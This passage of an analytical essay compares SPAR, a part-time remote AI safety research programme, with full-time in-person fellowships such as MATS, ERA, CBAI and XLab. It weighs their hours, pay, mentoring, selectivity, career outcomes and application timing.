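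Kairos replies that it is claiming only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they are more valuable, and that the field still lacks strong researchers. It has also responded to the shortage of generalists by setting up the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 of them, with Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley. One could argue in SPAR's defence that it gives mentors practice in managing people, which is a generalist's skill. This defence is weaker for mentees, because the April essay says that research fellows seldom go into other kinds of work.

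A junior residency may not fill the gap either. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing*, a separate study from 2026, thought an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while the judgement and contacts required for senior jobs take years to build. If they are right, the field should look for experienced managers in other fields, and SPAR's openness to mid-career professionals matters more than its size.

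The April essay says that the field gains less than it used to from each additional researcher, "especially outside the top 10%" of research talent. This is the essay's strongest challenge to SPAR's growth. SPAR can still justify growing as a way to find exceptional people, since a larger intake should contain more of them and some would be hard to spot from an application. But the value of a round then depends on how many such people it finds and what they do next, and the number of mentees is a poor guide to either.

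## How does part-time remote research differ from a full-time fellowship in person?

A full-time fellowship offers roughly 1.4 to 7.4 times as many hours of research as a SPAR round, along with pay and daily contact with other researchers. SPAR mentees can keep their jobs or continue their degrees and stay in their own country, and SPAR is easier to get into.

The closest comparisons are the summer programmes near universities. ERA runs one in Cambridge, England. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has offices in Harvard Square, and the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) is part of the University of Chicago. MATS, which began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, is now based mainly in Berkeley and London, and Pivotal is in London.

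The table compares SPAR's spring 2026 round with four of these programmes in summer 2026, counting a full-time week as 40 hours. ERA's pay is calculated from the annual salary of £34,125 listed by Opportunities for Youth (2026). CBAI's terms come from Ogar's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)* (2026), XLab's from *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, and MATS's from MATS itself.

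| Programme | Weeks | Hours | Pay | Housing | Visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 13 | 65–260 | None | None (remote) | Not needed |
| ERA | 10 | 400 | about £6,560 | Yes | Support given |
| CBAI | 9 | 360 | $10,000 | For people from elsewhere | No sponsorship |
| XLab | 10 | 400 | $10,000 | Yes | No sponsorship |
| MATS | 12 | 480 | $15,000 | Yes | Open to all nationalities |

### Hours of research

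A SPAR mentee who works 10 hours a week does 130 hours in a round, about a third of what an ERA fellow does. The upper limit is a little uncertain, because in January 2026 SPAR's home page gave a range of 5 to 40 hours a week, although SPAR told mentors to plan for 5 to 20. Someone who worked 40 hours a week would do 520 in a round, more than a MATS fellow, but few people with a job or a full course load could manage that.

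A SPAR project with four mentees may get as much work as a full-time fellow's project. Together the mentees put in between 260 and 1,040 hours, though they lose some of that time to coordination. The larger difference is in what each person learns, because a mentee who does a quarter of a project gets less practice at the other parts.

The difference in funding often grows after the programmes officially end. About 75% of MATS fellows continue on a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to CBAI, roughly half of its first cohort received one to four months of extra funding. Pivotal offers up to six months for strong projects. Many SPAR teams also continue their work, but without a stipend from the programme.

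In-person fellows often have more say over the question they study than SPAR mentees, who join a project the mentor has already designed. At XLab, each fellow chooses a research question, defends its importance and finds an outside expert to advise on it, with help from staff. XLab describes this as practice for leading a research programme and says it does not want research assistants. At MATS, fellows and mentors develop the research direction together. A beginner may well be better off with a mentor's project, since choosing a good question is one of the harder parts of research.

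### Time with a mentor

The programmes differ less in mentor time than in the hours participants work. In autumn 2025, a SPAR project had about four mentees, so a mentor who gave 2 to 10 hours a week and divided them equally spent between half an hour and two and a half hours on each. CBAI promises its fellows one to two hours of mentor time a week, which is within that range. MATS had about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors in summer 2026, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, but that ratio does not show how many hours each fellow got.

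SPAR mentees may even get more supervision per hour of work. A mentee who works 10 hours a week might get one hour of a mentor's time, while a CBAI fellow who works 40 hours gets one to two.

Full-time fellows spend most of the week without their mentor, so the programmes employ research managers to help them. CBAI had at least two for up to 15 fellows in spring 2026, or about seven or eight fellows each. Pivotal's fellows meet weekly with their mentor and also get weekly support from a research manager. If SPAR had two managers, each would have about 200 mentees. The programmes differ much more in this support than in mentor time, and the difference matters most when the mentor is busy or inexperienced.

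### Pay and access

SPAR is unpaid, although Kairos was considering stipends in 2026. This may not matter much to someone who gives it five hours a week, but twenty hours a week adds up to 260 hours. At the rate of CBAI's stipend, about $28 an hour, that work would be worth about $7,200. A student who has to earn money over the summer may be unable to work that much unpaid, but could afford to take a paid fellowship.

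Funding for research expenses differs less between the programmes. A SPAR project can apply for up to $30,000, or $7,500 each for a team of four, though the typical mentee probably has less. CBAI offers each fellow up to $10,000 for computing, XLab gives technical fellows $4,000, and MATS budgeted $12,000.

Full-time fellowships exclude people in other ways. XLab expects fellows to make the programme their primary commitment, without a full course load or substantial hours in another job. It accepts only people who can already work in the United States, and CBAI has a similar rule, so a student in India or Nigeria without US work authorisation can't attend either. In 2026, the *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, offered $8,000 for ten weeks on campus and was open only to Stanford students.

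Some in-person programmes are open to people from other countries. ERA pays for visas, travel and lodging, and about half of MATS fellows come from abroad. But fellows still have to leave home for two or three months, which is hard for people with children or a job they can't risk losing.

MATS has some remote places too. In summer 2026 fellows could work remotely if that suited their mentor. For winter 2027, MATS prefers people to come to Berkeley or London but will consider exceptional candidates for remote places case by case. It has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month, or about $17,700 for the 12 weeks.

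### Getting in

Full-time fellowships generally accept about 3 to 5% of applicants. Pivotal puts its own rate at around 3% and that of similar programmes at 1 to 5%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. SPAR accepted about 17% in spring 2026, but its rate probably fell to around 8 to 12% that autumn, so it may no longer be far above MATS's.

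Even with similar acceptance rates, SPAR and a full-time fellowship would not be equally hard to enter, because different people apply. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted by a full-time fellowship has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or the equivalent. Many SPAR mentees have no research experience.

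MATS also filters applicants before any mentor sees them, whereas people applying to SPAR apply to mentors from the start. MATS first used a language model to remove those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then used language models to score the rest against written criteria. Only 804 of the 2,203 applicants got far enough to apply to particular mentors.

For its largest track, which covers experimental work, MATS combined the scores like this:

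composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

It then multiplied the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the work they were applying to do, and by 0.60 if the field was distant. Suppose two people each score 80 out of 100 for research, one in a directly relevant field and the other in a distant one. The first gets 40 points towards the composite and the second gets 24. That 16-point difference is more than the 15 points that a perfect score for soft skills would add. A physicist new to AI could still get in, but would need to be much stronger in other parts of the application.

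### What being in one place may add

In an online programme, people mostly talk to their mentor and their own team. The roadmap points out that on-site fellows can also meet the other mentors and fellows, and researchers who work in the same building. ERA holds more than 30 events in ten weeks and employs someone to organise social events. CBAI provides lunch and dinner on weekdays, and it expects fellows with a local mentor to spend at least one day a week in the mentor's lab. XLab's 15 to 20 fellows share an office and living space.

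An in-person fellow whose code fails can ask the person at the next desk, while a SPAR mentee may have to wait until the weekly meeting. People who have watched a fellow work for ten weeks can also recommend them for a job with some confidence. SPAR offers virtual coffee chats, some in-person meetups and a career fair at Demo Day, but these give other researchers much less chance to get to know a mentee.

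Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from the programmes' own advertising. MATS fellows rated their programme 9.4 out of 10, and Pivotal fellows rated theirs 8.8. Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and do not measure the effect of the research.

After taking over the Global Challenges Project, a series of short residential workshops, Kairos, which also runs SPAR, concluded that the workshops were "among the most effective talent interventions in the ecosystem". It thinks they are the best way it knows to get people who have already encountered AI safety to move into it full-time. Kairos gave no figures for this and was hiring for a new workshops team when it wrote, but it had no obvious reason to underrate its own remote programme.

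If Kairos is right, people may gain some of the benefit of meeting in person in days rather than months. That would favour a mixed format like that of MARS, another part-time programme, which begins with a full-time week on site and continues online. Kairos expected to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. Those 180 or so places would be too few for all of SPAR's 500 or more mentees, but two workshops could fit the most promising tenth.

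Kairos is also trying to make referrals depend less on who has met whom. Its shared database, Talent Commons, lets organisations search for promising people from one another's programmes. Participants can see their own profiles or opt out. In 2026 Kairos was still testing the database with a few American organisations.

### MATS's 80 per cent

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, which is roughly 360 of its 446 fellows over four years. Kairos's own count comes to at most 8% of its participants. These figures do not show that a full-time fellowship works ten times as well as SPAR.

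MATS picks people who already have relevant research skills, and many would probably have found work in the field without it. If 70% would have done so anyway, the 80% share who do so after MATS is an increase of 10 percentage points. If only 20% would have, it is an increase of 60. Many SPAR mentees are years from looking for a full-time job, and they spend far fewer hours on their programme than MATS participants do.

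Kairos and MATS also count differently. Kairos's strict count covers all its programmes, not only SPAR, and some recent MATS alumni may still be on extensions that MATS pays for.

*Where do AI safety fellows go* also found that about 80% of fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal but not SPAR, were working in AI safety. This is weaker support than it looks, because the author judged quickly who was working in AI safety, without a formal definition, and could include only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field have less reason to list it.

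Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the two formats. MATS may be in the best position to try one, since its remote and on-site fellows went through the same admissions process. This would remove much of the difference in how participants are selected, but not all of it, because MATS does not assign remote places at random.

### Doing one and then the other

The roadmap recommends SPAR as the default entry point to research, followed by a full-time fellowship, because a part-time project can produce a first paper that helps with applications to more selective programmes. According to the roadmap, this may take several part-time projects in a row, and people who already have several machine learning publications should skip the part-time stage and apply to the top fellowships or for jobs.

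The dates suit people who do SPAR in the autumn and then apply for a full-time fellowship. SPAR's autumn 2025 round ended on 20 December, before the summer 2026 application deadlines of MATS (18 January), XLab (15 March), CBAI (12 April) and Pivotal (3 May). The spring round began after the MATS deadline and ended on 16 May, after all four deadlines had passed. A spring mentee could describe a project in progress in an application but would rarely have a finished paper to show.

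yeedrag followed roughly this path, taking part in SPAR in autumn 2025 and then accepting a place at Astra, a paid fellowship in Berkeley. SPAR had first told yeedrag that every project had said no. Two mentors who had held interviews then got in touch, surprised by the result, and Kairos corrected what seems to have been a misunderstanding about how selection worked.

These are yeedrag's own estimates of the time each application took:

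| Programme | Format | Hours spent applying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Online, unpaid | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | In person, paid | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra | In person, paid | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | In person, paid | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | In person, paid | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| MARS | Mostly online, unpaid | 4 | Rejected in the second round |

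Applying for an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI took three more hours, bringing the total to about 61 if the coding test shared by MATS and Astra is counted once. That is nearly as long as the shortest SPAR round. MARS, which is unpaid and mostly online, turned down someone whom two paid fellowships accepted, so the order of difficulty is only approximate. It is also hard to say how much SPAR helped yeedrag, who already had a first-author conference paper and had done an internship testing AI systems for weaknesses.

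SPAR looks like one way into MATS, but most MATS fellows seem to have arrived by another route. *Where do AI safety fellows go* found 218 people with MATS on their LinkedIn profiles, of whom 33 had done another fellowship first. Only 13 people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, in either direction. These are probably undercounts, since people are less likely to list a less selective programme.

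The choice also depends on what someone wants to study. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp (another part-time online programme) and labelled them by theme to see what kinds of research the field is training people to do. The entries are not directly comparable, because a SPAR entry is usually one defined project, while a MATS stream can cover a mentor's wider research and take several fellows.

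SPAR seems to offer relatively more to people interested in policy. About 45 of its 137 projects in spring 2026, or 33%, were in policy and governance. At MATS that summer, 17 of the 126 offers went to people who had selected the policy and strategy track and 20 to people who had selected technical governance, together at most 29% of offers. The share of offers for policy and governance work was probably lower, because applicants could select several tracks and some of these people may have received places in experimental research.
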